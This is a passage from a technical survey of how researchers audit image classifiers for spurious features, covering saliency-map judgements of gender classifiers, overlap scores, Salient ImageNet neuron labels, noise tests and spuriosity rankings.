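- one with menus for altering the bird

In the editable version, each of six menus changed one part of the bird, such as turning a red wing blue. The prediction and explanation changed where the edit affected them. Each menu had two options, so there were $2^6 = 64$ possible pictures. Twelve participants found this overwhelming, but 20 found it useful for understanding the classifier's reasoning. In 61 of 72 trials, they made one change at a time and reversed it before trying the next, as a careful auditor would, although nobody had told them to. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend that future interfaces allow only one edit at a time.

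Participants liked the pointing version best overall, and significantly more than the static and editable versions. But the four versions did not differ significantly in how well people thought they understood the classifier. The study also can't show whether editing helps people find faults, because the explanations were mock-ups, participants had about two minutes with each, and their task was to name the most and least important parts of the bird.

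Users also could not have found two of the faults in the 2022 study with the menus, because the menus covered only parts of the bird and gave no way to remove a cactus or water. An interface for audits would need menus for the background too, and its designers would have to anticipate which background features to include.

Panigrahi and colleagues warn that editing could encourage confirmation bias, because people might keep changing the picture until the explanation matches what they expected. Someone who believed that the classifier used colour could try several edits and remember only the one that seemed to support that belief. Recording every edit, and writing down the expected result beforehand, would make this harder.

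### No group without explanations

All 18 practitioners in the bird study had the full interface, so nobody knows how many faults they would have found without the maps and concepts. Some faults were visible in the pictures alone. A practitioner who opened the cell of grosbeaks mistaken for goldfinches would see yellow birds there and red birds among the correct predictions, and could guess the cause without any explanation method.

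Balayn and colleagues compare the results with their preliminary interviews, in which people proposed vaguer corrections and mostly didn't check their ideas. But the interviewees discussed a hypothetical classifier based on a few sample pictures, while the practitioners in the bird study could click through hundreds of predictions. The improvement could come from easy access to the pictures, and Balayn and colleagues attribute much of the interface's usefulness to its interactivity.

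A small study shows why the missing group, one that sees no explanations, matters. Im, Andreas and Zhou (*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, 2023) randomly divided 43 people with some machine-learning experience into seven groups, one of which saw no explanations. In one task, participants chose which of two classifiers was more likely to be right about whether a picture contained a train or bus. The group without explanations chose correctly 67.8% of the time, compared with 80.0% for people who saw SmoothGrad maps only during practice and 48.9% for those who had them throughout. Neither difference from the group without explanations was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but with about six people per group, only a very large effect would have been significant.

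In the other task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a classifier's answer. If the classifier had found no train or bus in the original, blurring did not change its answer. Of the people without explanations, 83% described this simple pattern afterwards, compared with 12.5% of those who had SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps. Im and colleagues suggest that people who had maps for every picture concentrated on reading each one and so missed simple patterns across pictures. Their study did not test spurious correlations, so the result may not carry over to cactuses and water. Testing that would require a second group of practitioners with the same bird pictures, confusion matrix and expert notes, but no maps or concepts.

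## A face gender classifier judged by where it looks

The practitioners in the bird study mostly examined the classifier's mistakes. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment*, designed a procedure that makes people check correct predictions too. For every photograph, a person looks at the saliency map and decides whether the marked area is reasonable. Combining this judgement with whether the prediction was right gives four groups, which Gao and colleagues call the *Reasonability Matrix*. These examples come from a classifier that labels people as male or female:

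| | Reasonable map | Unreasonable map |
|---|---|---|
| Right prediction | The map marks the person | The map marks a man's bicycle |
| Wrong prediction | The map marks a man's beard | The map marks a horse |

For each map, the annotator says whether the marked area contains the details needed to tell the person's gender and whether it contains details unrelated to gender. The map is reasonable only if the first answer is yes and the second is no. A map that marks both a man's face and his bicycle is therefore unreasonable, even though the face alone would have been enough.

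### Retraining with human outlines

Gao and colleagues took 5,000 photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, half with captions mentioning men and half with captions mentioning women. The photographs show people in their surroundings rather than cropped faces, so a map can highlight a skateboard or a tennis racket. The researchers trained ResNet-50, a common network design, on 3,500 photographs, used 750 to diagnose the classifier, and tested it on the remaining 750.

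One annotator judged the maps for the 750 diagnosis photographs and found 232 unreasonable. The classifier got 119 photographs wrong, and 295 had a wrong prediction, an unreasonable map or both. So 176 correct predictions had unreasonable maps, which someone who examined only the errors would have missed.

The annotator then outlined the area that should have been bright in each of the 295 photographs, and Gao and colleagues used these outlines to retrain the classifier. For a photograph with an outline, the training procedure tries to minimise

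$$\alpha L_{\text{prediction}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{attention}}, \qquad L_{\text{attention}} = \text{dist}(M, M')$$

Here $L_{\text{prediction}}$ is the usual penalty for a wrong answer, $M$ is the classifier's map, $M'$ is the human outline, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two penalties. The classifier's maps come from Grad-CAM, which weights each feature map in a late layer by its effect on the class score and then adds them up.

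The researchers compared four versions of the classifier, which differed in the outlines used for retraining. Three people judged every test map from each version, and the majority decided:

| Outlines used | Right, reasonable | Right, unreasonable | Wrong, reasonable | Wrong, unreasonable | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 306 | 310 | 33 | 101 | 82.13% |
| 119 wrong predictions | 456 | 163 | 87 | 44 | 82.53% |
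| 232 unreasonable maps | 497 | 117 | 99 | 37 | 81.86% |
| All 295 | 518 | 104 | 94 | 34 | 82.93% |

Retraining with all the outlines raised the share of reasonable maps from 45.2% to 81.6%, but reduced the number of errors only from 134 to 128. Most of the errors had unreasonable maps before retraining and reasonable ones afterwards.

Retraining may have switched the classifier from using objects to using people, with little effect on accuracy because both were informative. Or the classifier may still use the objects, and retraining may mainly have changed the maps. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) describes how developers can fine-tune a classifier to move its maps towards human outlines or away from them. Once developers have trained a classifier to produce good maps, those maps are weaker evidence of what it uses.

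Test accuracy can't show whether the classifier relies on objects, because the test photographs probably contained the same links between objects and gender. A test on women with skateboards and men with kitchenware would have been more informative.

The outlines did help when training photographs were scarce. Gao and colleagues measured the benefit with the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random member of one class above a random member of the other. The outlines raised the AUC by 7.7% with one training photograph per class and by 1.9% with 50.

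The judgements also depend on who makes them. The single annotator accepted 69% of the original classifier's maps, whereas the three judges accepted only 45% of the maps from the version retrained without outlines. The photographs and the classifier were different, but a gap this large suggests that the standards differed too. The three judges agreed well with one another, but they had all watched the same 15-minute video about what to look for.

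### A tool that suggests the judgements

Judging the test maps took participants five days on average. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023) built a tool called DeepFuse to reduce this work, described in *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*. An object detector identifies what is in the bright part of each map, choosing from 80 types of object. The user ticks the relevant types, such as "person". The software then sorts the maps into reasonable and unreasonable and suggests outlines, and the user can correct both the sorting and the outlines.

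The user chooses one of three rules for evaluating the retrained classifier. The *strict* rule accepts a map if it marks only relevant objects, the *moderate* rule if it marks mostly relevant objects, and the *relaxed* rule if it overlaps with any relevant object. A map that marks a man's face and his bicycle fails the strict rule but passes the relaxed one, so the same classifier can look much better or worse depending on the rule.

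Twelve people who build image classifiers tried the tool over two days, using it for about 45 minutes in total. They examined a gender classifier whose training data had a green star planted in the corner of a third of the men's photographs. In the diagnosis and test photographs, Sun and colleagues put the star on every woman and no man. The classifier was right on 74% of photographs without stars but on only 43.8% of the diagnosis photographs, where it labelled 77.6% of the women as men. This shows directly that the classifier used the star. The pedestrian and bird experiments did not include such a check.

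Each participant's corrections produced a new classifier. On the test photographs, the results were:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Reasonable maps |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.6% | 51.8% |
| Retrained without outlines | 79.0% | 79.4% |
| Retrained with outlines (average of 12) | 82.95% | 89.55% |

Most of the improvement came from retraining, and the outlines added about four points of accuracy. Even this is hard to interpret, because stars appeared only on women in both the diagnosis photographs, where participants drew their outlines, and the test photographs. A classifier retrained on the diagnosis photographs could have improved its score by learning the opposite rule about stars. The maps suggest this is not the whole explanation, but a test with stars on men would have ruled it out.

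All 12 participants recognised the star's effect. But Sun and colleagues had explained the general problem to them beforehand, a green star is as easy to notice as the printed dates in the pedestrian photographs, and the study had no comparison group without the tool.

Participants liked the procedure, and ten said it gave them a more varied and rigorous view of a classifier. But six pointed out that people could disagree about the proper area. One response is to collect outlines from several people. According to *From Attribution to Action* (2025), a method called MAGI trains on such outlines to reflect different perspectives, while other methods use no human outlines.

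### Scoring the overlap

One developer whom Sun and colleagues interviewed before building DeepFuse complained that showing good or bad maps is often "cherry picking". If people have already outlined the proper region in every photograph, software can score all the maps instead. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, propose three scores for this. Let $G$ be the set of pixels inside the human outline and $S$ the set of pixels that the saliency map marks as important. Then

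$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G \cup S|}, \qquad \text{GTC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{SC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|}$$

*Intersection over union* (IoU) is the area shared by the outlined region and the region the map marks, divided by the total area the two cover. *Ground truth coverage* (GTC) is the share of the outlined region that the map marks, and *saliency coverage* (SC) is the share of the marked region that lies inside the outline. All three range from 0 to 1.

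Suppose a photograph shows a man with a bicycle, and the outline around the man contains 400 pixels. A map marks 225 pixels, of which 125 are on the man and 100 on the bicycle. The two sets together cover 400 + 225 − 125 = 500 pixels, so

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{125}{500} = 0.25, \qquad \text{GTC} = \frac{125}{400} \approx 0.31, \qquad \text{SC} = \frac{125}{225} \approx 0.56$$

Two very different maps would have the same IoU:

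| What the map marks | Pixels marked | Pixels on the man | IoU | GTC | SC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the man and the bicycle | 225 | 125 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Only the man's face | 100 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| The man, the bicycle and the street | 1,600 | 400 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Most auditors would accept the map of the face and question the one that includes the street, but only the two coverage scores distinguish them. Boggust and colleagues combine the scores with whether the prediction was right, which gives eight patterns:

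| Scores | If the prediction is right | If the prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | The classifier may use the same region as a person would | The picture may be hard or its label ambiguous, such as a moped that the classifier calls a motor scooter |
| High SC, low GTC | Part of the object was enough, such as a tractor's tyre | Part of the object was not enough |
| High GTC, low SC | The surroundings may have helped, such as the tracks under a streetcar | The surroundings may have misled the classifier |
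| Low IoU | Something outside the outline may have been enough, such as a snowmobiler's helmet | The classifier may have responded to something else, such as a church behind a moped |

An auditor looking for unintended features could start with correct predictions that have a low SC. A high IoU isn't necessarily the goal, since a person can recognise a dog from its face alone. In the experiment with human outlines, the best classifier had an average IoU of only 0.36, but the judges accepted 81.6% of its maps.

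IoU can rise even when people judge the maps to be worse. Gao and colleagues also retrained an Attention Branch Network, which has a separate component for producing its maps. Its average IoU rose from 0.19 to 0.29, but the share of maps that people judged reasonable fell from 22.9% to 5.9%. The new maps were more spread out, so they covered more of the person, which increased the overlap, but the number that included unrelated objects also rose, from 576 to 706 out of 750.

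The scores also depend on the cutoff for counting a pixel as marked. For gradient maps, Boggust and colleagues counted a pixel as marked if its value was more than one standard deviation above the average. A lower cutoff would mark more pixels, which never lowers GTC but often lowers SC. Auditors should therefore use the same cutoff for every classifier they compare.

### Which feature of the face

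Even an SC of 1 shows only that the marked pixels are inside the outline, not which features the classifier used there. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, describe an age classifier whose maps marked the eyes in three faces. An annotator who saw only the maps would probably have written "eyes" each time. According to their analysis, though, the classifier had used large irises and round eyes to recognise a young child, the visible white of the eye and the eyebrows for a young adult, and wrinkles and tear sacs for someone over 60.

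*Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2018) investigated a commercial IBM gender classifier that was less accurate for dark-skinned women than for other people. On portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, the classifier correctly identified the gender of 82.5% of dark-skinned women and at least 98.5% of every other group.

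To test whether skin tone caused the classifier's errors, Muthukumar and colleagues digitally lightened the skin of 212 dark-skinned women, about 35 of whom the classifier had misclassified. One method corrected 5 predictions, and a more realistic one corrected 9. The researchers conclude that skin tone alone has a minimal effect. That is a little too strong, because the more realistic method corrected about a quarter of the errors, though most of the errors must have had another cause.

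Many of the misclassified women had short hair. But when the researchers trained other classifiers on faces cropped to exclude hair, those classifiers were also less accurate for dark-skinned women. So a classifier can show this gap without seeing hair, although the IBM classifier may still have used it.

Muthukumar and colleagues trained another network on photographs of celebrities to find out which parts of the face could matter. For each photograph, they searched for a minimal set of features that would produce the same prediction on their own. These were mainly the lips, eyes and cheeks for women, and the nose and forehead for men. The women's lips looked pink or red, and the researchers suggest that the network associated make-up with women because celebrities often wear it in photographs.

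If so, a developer who considers make-up an unintended feature would get no warning from the Reasonability Matrix, because the maps would mark the face and annotators would accept them. But "make-up" is also an interpretation. The shape of the lips could matter as well as their colour, and Muthukumar and colleagues did not remove the lipstick to check.

Altering faces is a more direct test. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) did this with synthetic faces that varied in skin tone and hair length. An automatic summary can still miss a feature that changed. In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025), software reversed a gender prediction by altering a face and shortening the hair, but the importance scores did not show the shorter hair because hair length wasn't on the list of attributes.

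Facial expression may matter too. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested gender classifiers on computer-generated faces. One of them, InsightFace, correctly classified 84.8% of the "happy" women but only 28.5% of the "unhappy" ones. The image generator may have changed more than the expression, so this doesn't prove that the classifier relied on smiles. But the cause could easily be within the face, where an annotator would consider a bright patch reasonable.

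### What counts as intended

All these judgements assume that somebody knows which features a gender classifier should use. For most objects this is fairly clear, but for gender it depends on what the label means. In *Fairness through Feedback*, Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025) distinguish between sex (largely biological), gender (how people identify) and gender expression (how they present themselves). They note that companies typically don't document whether their products classify gender or sex.

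If the label means sex, jaw shape could be an intended feature and make-up an unintended one. If it means gender expression, make-up, hair and clothing are intended features. If it means gender, Quaresmini and Zanotti argue that no facial feature is enough. They cite results for four commercial services, which on average recognised 98.3% of women and 97.6% of men from photographs, but only 87.3% of trans women and 70.5% of trans men.

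People who build and study these classifiers disagree about which features the classifiers should use. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says its gender label describes physical appearance in a particular image and should not be used to determine someone's identity. It warns that a male actor in a long-haired wig and earrings might be labelled female. Under this definition, using long hair is expected, whereas Balayn and colleagues treated it as a stereotype in their pedestrian classifier. Sun and colleagues give neckties as an example of an irrelevant object, although neckties are a common part of gender expression. Their gender labels came from captions, so they record how strangers described the person in the photograph, and those strangers may have relied on the necktie.

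Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, go further and question whether such predictions have a coherent meaning. They trained classifiers on altered versions of the COCO photographs to see how much information about gender remained, with an AUC of 50% corresponding to guessing.

| What the classifier received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 93.4% |
| Person on a black background | 92.7% |
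| Background, with the person's exact shape blocked out | 79.6% |
| List of objects in the photograph | 75.4% |
| White silhouette on a black background | 74.8% |
| Background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| Positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
| Average amounts of red, green and blue | 58.0% |

The average colour is informative partly because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women are in close-ups. Skateboards and ties were among the objects most associated with men, and handbags and hair driers among those most associated with women. Meister and colleagues suggest that a classifier trained on such photographs might be predicting the gender of the person most likely to hold an umbrella. They conclude that its output may have little to do with its developers' idea of gender.

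The experiment shows that the photographs contain all these cues, but not that an ordinary gender classifier uses them, because each row of the table describes a classifier that could use only the cues that had not been removed. Removing the background lowered the AUC by less than one point, so the background adds little when the person is visible. A classifier might use it anyway, and Gao and colleagues' saliency maps suggest that some do.

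An audit is still useful without an agreed list of intended features, because the auditor can rule out particular cues, such as a green star, a bicycle or the colour of the grass. Meister and colleagues recommend deciding which cues are permissible in each context and involving the people affected. The decision could differ between a shop that wants rough statistics about its customers and a security system that checks identities.

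This reply is convincing for objects and backgrounds, but less so for hair, make-up and clothes, where the decision depends on which definition of the label the auditor accepts. It also changes what the Reasonability Matrix means. An "unreasonable" map can show a cue that the auditor has ruled out, but because nobody has established what the right features would be, a "reasonable" map shows only that the annotator saw no such cue.

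Once an auditor has decided that a model shouldn't use a cue, the next step is to alter that cue. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, did this with models that answer questions about pictures, such as whether the person shown could become a teacher. They measured how much more often a model answered "yes" for men than for women, then hid objects or blurred the background and measured again. Blacking out 10% of the objects changed LLaVA-OneVision's gap by an average of 20.1% of its original size. Changes in lighting, which was only weakly related to gender in most of the photographs, had little effect.

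## ImageNet classes whose internal features people labelled

With SECA, people have to annotate new saliency maps whenever a developer retrains the network. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) instead had people label neurons in a network's second-to-last layer, each of which outputs a high number when a certain pattern is in the picture. Once people have established that a neuron responds to water, software can use that neuron to find the water in many other photographs, and developers can then test other classifiers on those photographs.

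Singla and Feizi call a feature *core* if it is always part of the object, such as a duck's head, and *spurious* if it tends to appear with the object but isn't part of it, such as the water around the duck. An early version of the definition counted a feature as spurious if one could remove it and still recognise the object, which led workers to call a dog's limbs spurious.

The distinction depends on whether a feature is part of the object, not on what a developer wants, so a spurious feature isn't always unintended. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) gives the example of a burning match. The flame isn't part of the matchstick and can be bright enough to hide it, but it is good evidence that a matchstick is there.

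### Voting on neurons

Singla and Feizi began with an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Adversarial training slightly alters each training picture to cause as much error as possible, and the network learns to classify the altered pictures correctly. The neurons of such networks often respond to things people can recognise.

The network has 2,048 of these neurons, too many for people to inspect for every class. Singla and Feizi therefore calculated how much each neuron $j$ contributes to the score for class $c$:

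$$I_{c,j} = \bar{r}_j(c) \cdot w_{c,j}$$

Here $\bar{r}_j(c)$ is the neuron's average output over the training images that the network assigns to the class, and $w_{c,j}$ is the weight that connects the neuron to the class score. A neuron with an average output of 2 and a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6, which is more than the 0.2 from a neuron with an average output of 4 and a weight of 0.05. People saw the five neurons with the highest contributions to each class.

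An earlier method picked the neurons most closely related to the network's errors. Singla and Feizi avoided this because it would miss spurious features that led to correct predictions. The practitioners in the bird study also tended to overlook such features.

For each neuron, workers on Mechanical Turk saw the five class images that activated it most, heatmaps of where it was active, and versions of the images that software had altered to raise the neuron's output. These altered images, which Singla and Feizi call *feature attacks*, help when a heatmap covers two things. One heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the feature attack showed that the neuron responded to the wires.

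The workers also saw a definition of the class and three ordinary photographs of it. They said whether the neuron focused on the main object, a separate object or the background, and gave a reason. Five workers judged each neuron, and a neuron counted as spurious if at least three of them chose a separate object or the background. In their reasons, workers mentioned the "highlighted" regions more than 1,200 times and the "amplified" ones only 29 times, so they seem to have relied mostly on the heatmaps.

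The first study covered 232 classes, mainly those on which two networks had done best or worst. The 205 workers judged 1,160 class-neuron pairs, five per class, and found 160 spurious, in 93 classes. All five neurons were spurious for the classes space bar, miniskirt and seat belt. Spurious neurons were more common among those ranked fourth and fifth than among the top three, which suggests that checking more than five neurons per class would reveal more spurious ones.

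Singla and colleagues later extended the labels to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Workers judged 630 of the 5,000 class-neuron pairs spurious, across 357 classes. The same neuron can be core for one class and spurious for another. For example, one that probably responds to mountains was judged core for valleys and volcanoes but spurious for skis, marmots and the Alpine ibex. The ibex vote was three to two, and the two dissenters were convinced that the heatmaps marked the animal.

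### Whether a label holds for more than five pictures

A worker who has seen five pictures of ducks on water can't know whether the neuron also responds to water in the next 60, so Singla and Feizi ran a second study. For each spurious neuron, they took the 65 training images of the class that activated it most, about 5% of the class. Workers compared heatmaps for the five images with the highest activation in this set with heatmaps for the five with the lowest. For 152 of the 160 neurons, the majority of workers agreed that both sets of heatmaps marked the same thing.

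For the larger collection, Singla and colleagues extended the check to the top 260 images. The labels held for 96.5% of the core neurons but only 86.8% of the spurious ones, whose labels an auditor needs most.

### Adding noise to the water

The labels provide a test for any classifier that uses ImageNet's classes. Let $m$ be the neuron's heatmap, with values from 0 to 1. Software adds random noise $z$ to the picture $x$ only where the heatmap is bright:

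$$x^{*} = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

The noise strength $\sigma$ was usually 0.25, which left the content recognisable. Singla and Feizi preferred noise to black patches because networks aren't trained on pictures with them and might fail for that reason alone. If accuracy falls when noise is added to a region, the classifier was probably using that region. The test needs only the classifier's predictions, so an outside auditor could run it too.

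An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised drakes (male ducks) with 95.4% accuracy. Adding noise to the image regions linked to the class's two spurious neurons, such as the water, lowered accuracy by 42 and 46 percentage points, while noise on core regions such as the head lowered it by at most 5 points. For the class "band aid", whose spurious features include fingers, noise on spurious regions lowered accuracy by up to 43 points. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious neuron, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region.

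These comparisons aren't entirely fair, because a heatmap that covers more of the picture lets in more noise. Singla and Feizi repeated some of them with stronger noise on the core region, so that the total amount was about the same. They report similar trends, but the individual results are mixed. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points for one spurious and one core neuron per class:

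| Class | Noise on spurious region | Same $\sigma$ on core region | Matched total noise on core region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 46 | 5 | 17 |
| Ostrich | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| House finch | 25 | 3 | 60 |
| Coucal | 28 | 0 | 42 |
| Jacamar | 22 | 0 | 38 |

The spurious region still matters more for drakes and ostriches, but the core region now matters more for the other three birds. Neither comparison is neutral, since matching the total noise means adding stronger noise to each pixel of the core region. The drake result is convincing because it holds in both comparisons, but an auditor shouldn't draw conclusions about the house finch from this test.

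Singla and colleagues also found faults in the way the first study summarised its results across classes. It had measured the effects of noise on core and spurious regions using different images, and the two kinds of heatmap often overlapped. They revised the test by enlarging the core region slightly and treating everything outside it as spurious. *Core accuracy* $a_C$ is the accuracy with noise outside the core region, and *spurious accuracy* $a_S$ is the accuracy with noise inside it. Since some networks tolerate noise better than others, they divided the difference by the largest difference possible at that level of tolerance:

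$$\text{RCS} = \frac{a_C - a_S}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1-\bar{a})}, \qquad \bar{a} = \frac{a_C + a_S}{2}$$

RCS stands for relative core sensitivity. A network with accuracies of 60% and 40% has an RCS of 0.20. One with accuracies of 90% and 80% has a smaller difference but a higher RCS of 0.33, because its 10-point difference is a third of the 30 points possible for a network that tolerates noise so well.

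Across 42 networks, convolutional networks such as ResNet averaged 0.41, and transformers, a newer design, averaged 0.23. Ordinary accuracy didn't reveal such differences. For example, EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 were within 0.4 points of each other on unaltered pictures but 9 points apart in core accuracy.

### Sorting photographs by the cue

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, replaced the noise with a comparison of ordinary photographs. They argue that networks may behave differently on noisy pictures than on real ones, that the results depend too much on the noise settings, and that some networks have been trained with noise. Their method sorts the images of each class by *spuriosity*, the strength of the spurious cues in the image:

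$$s_c(x) = \frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i \in S(c)} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

$S(c)$ is the set of neurons that workers labelled spurious for class $c$, $r_i(x)$ is the output of neuron $i$ for image $x$, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are the mean and standard deviation of that output within the class. Images of otters in rippling water rank highest, and images of otters on land rank lowest.

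The *spurious gap* is a classifier's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked test images of a class minus its accuracy on the ten lowest-ranked. Averaged over the 357 classes with a spurious neuron, the gap was between 10 and 30 percentage points for all 89 networks in the study. The gap for one network on one class is imprecise, since classifying a single image differently changes it by 10 points.

Real photographs avoid the problems with noise, but they can differ in more than the cue. An otter in a wide view of a river may also be smaller. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, show how much this could matter. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled in the backgrounds and pasted the objects back at different sizes. These are a ResNet-50's accuracies with the object in the centre:

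| Object's share of the picture | Own background | Random background |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 65.9% | 46.6% |
| One sixteenth | 38.6% | 8.7% |

Changing the background alone lowered accuracy by 19 to 30 points, which is direct evidence that the network uses the background. But shrinking the object had a similar or larger effect, so the spurious gap underestimates the network's reliance on water if otters are smaller in the pictures with the most water, and overestimates it if they are smaller in the pictures on land.

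In about 16% of the classes, the gap was negative, meaning that networks did worse when the cue was strong. The average gap for "car wheel" was −54 points. If an image shows most of a car, a type of car is a reasonable answer, even though ImageNet's label is "car wheel". In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the highest-ranked images contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of the lowest-ranked. Many of these errors are therefore at least partly due to the labels.

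To reduce the gaps, Wang and colleagues retrained only the last layer of five networks, using the 100 lowest-ranked training images from each of the 357 classes. This reduced the gaps to below 5 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on random images from the same classes didn't close the gaps. However, they used the same neurons to select the training images and rank the test images, so the result provides no evidence about cues that those neurons don't detect.

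The noise test and the rankings use the same labels but can disagree about which network relies more on spurious features, as they do for CLIP. When CLIP classified pictures without training on ImageNet, its transformer versions had the lowest RCS of any network, which suggests heavy reliance on spurious features. In the rankings, CLIP used this way did better on images without the cue than the trend across the other networks would predict. The second result is more plausible because it comes from unaltered photographs and CLIP had less opportunity to learn correlations specific to ImageNet.

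### A feeder without a hummingbird

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) sets a stricter standard. It calls a spurious feature *harmful* if the feature alone is enough to make a classifier predict the class when the object is absent. A bird feeder would count as harmful if a classifier labelled an empty one "hummingbird", but water that only made a classifier slightly more confident about otters would not.

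They also started with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 but labelled combinations of neurons. For each class, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the neurons' contributions vary most across the training images. This splits the score for class $k$ into a sum of components:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant}$$

One component for hummingbirds was high for pictures with a feeder, which is fully visible in 15% of the training images. For each of the 128 largest components, software started with a plain grey image and altered it to make the component as high as possible. A person then examined the ten components whose generated images the network most confidently assigned to the class. A component counted as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the object, the same thing appeared in the five training images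 that activated the component most, and the heatmaps were mostly off the object.

One machine-learning researcher did this for all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours, or 45 seconds per class, and found 337 spurious components. A second person removed the doubtful ones, leaving 322 in 233 classes.

To test 100 of these features, Neuhaus and colleagues then collected 75 real photographs of each. Two people confirmed that each photograph showed the feature but not the object, such as a feeder without a hummingbird or graffiti without a freight car. Each classifier is evaluated by its AUC, which for the feeder is the probability that it gives a picture of a hummingbird a higher hummingbird score than a picture of only the feeder. This should be close to 1, since the second picture contains no hummingbird.

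They also tried a repair that needs no retraining: whenever a spurious component raises the class score, software subtracts its contribution. For other networks, the software first looks for the direction that best matches the component. These are some of the average AUCs:

| Network | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 that supplied the components | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| Singla and Feizi's robust ResNet-50 | 0.651 | 0.764 |
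| ConvNeXt-L, trained on the standard 1,000 classes | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on a larger version of ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.913 |

The scores exaggerate how often a feeder would fool a classifier, because Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least two of four chosen networks had already predicted the wrong class. They also tested ten photographs each for hummingbirds, gondolas and flagpoles without this filter. The robust network wrongly predicted hummingbird for 6, gondola for 8 and flagpole for 7, so that network does have the fault.

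A network can also have a high AUC and still misclassify many pictures. The last network in the table scored 0.93 for the class "quill" because it was more confident when there was a quill, but it still labelled more than 70% of the pictures of handwriting as quills. For "puck", it was wrong on every picture. In the training photographs the puck is tiny or out of view, and Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network never learned what a puck is.

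### One network as a stand-in for others

Labelling neurons takes much less work than SECA's annotation. Singla and Feizi paid $0.10 per answer, or about $8 an hour, so each answer took about 45 seconds. At that rate, five workers judging five neurons need about 19 minutes in total per class, while SECA's crowd workers needed 14 hours per class for the three animals. SECA's annotations are more detailed, but the neuron labels remain usable when a developer retrains the classifier or an auditor examines a different one.

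The labelled network may not use the same features as the classifier under audit. It is much less accurate, with Neuhaus and colleagues measuring 57.9% for Singla and Feizi's network, while many ordinary networks exceed 80%. Adversarial training also seems to increase reliance on spurious features, since it lowered the average RCS of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. Wang and colleagues reply that this reliance makes such a network more suitable for finding spurious features.

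Their main evidence that the labels transfer is that different networks tend to have large spurious gaps for the same classes. The average correlation between two networks was 0.69, and the gaps varied about three times as much between classes as between networks. Wang and colleagues conclude that the training data matters far more than how developers train the network. This is probably right for networks trained on ImageNet, but a correlation of 0.69 means two networks share only about half of the variation, and some of that shared variation may come from photographs that are hard for every network.

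The repair by Neuhaus and colleagues removed 36% of the shortfall from a perfect AUC in the network that supplied the components and 32% in the other robust ResNet-50, but only 8% in the ConvNeXt-L trained on the same 1,000 classes. The ConvNeXt-L made many of the same mistakes, so different networks often learn the same feature, but its position inside the network seems much less consistent.

None of these tests can detect a feature that only the other network uses, because they all start from the labelled network's list. That list is incomplete even for the labelled network. Salient ImageNet reports no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes that Neuhaus and colleagues tested, including hummingbirds, freight cars and tench, although SECA's annotators recorded anglers' faces, grass and trees for tench. One reason is that a class's top five neurons often respond to nearly the same pictures.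 For the class "groom", four of the five did, and workers voted three of those four spurious and one core.

In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) point out that the labels identify no cues to test for nearly two thirds of ImageNet's classes, and they had a language model suggest cues instead. They measured the spurious gap in models that answer questions about pictures. GPT-4o-mini recognised objects in everyday scenes 88.0% of the time with the cue and 67.6% without it. These figures describe the worst cases they found, because they reported the cue with the largest gap for each object.

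For tasks outside ImageNet, Wang and colleagues kept the robust network's neurons and trained only a new last layer, which takes minutes. On a collection of faces, this revealed suits and ties as features for the class "male" and the colour pink for "female". In a hair-colour task, the highest- and lowest-ranked pictures differed in skin colour, although Singla and Feizi had warned that heatmaps might not reveal such attributes. These findings describe the robust network with its new last layer, so an auditor of a separately trained gender classifier would still have to measure that classifier's accuracy on women in suits and ties.

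## Melanoma classifiers examined by dermatologists

An auditor can use software to produce *counterfactual images*, which are versions of an image altered to change the output of the classifier being audited. People then compare the versions and name the differences. This method doesn't rely on another network's neuron labels.

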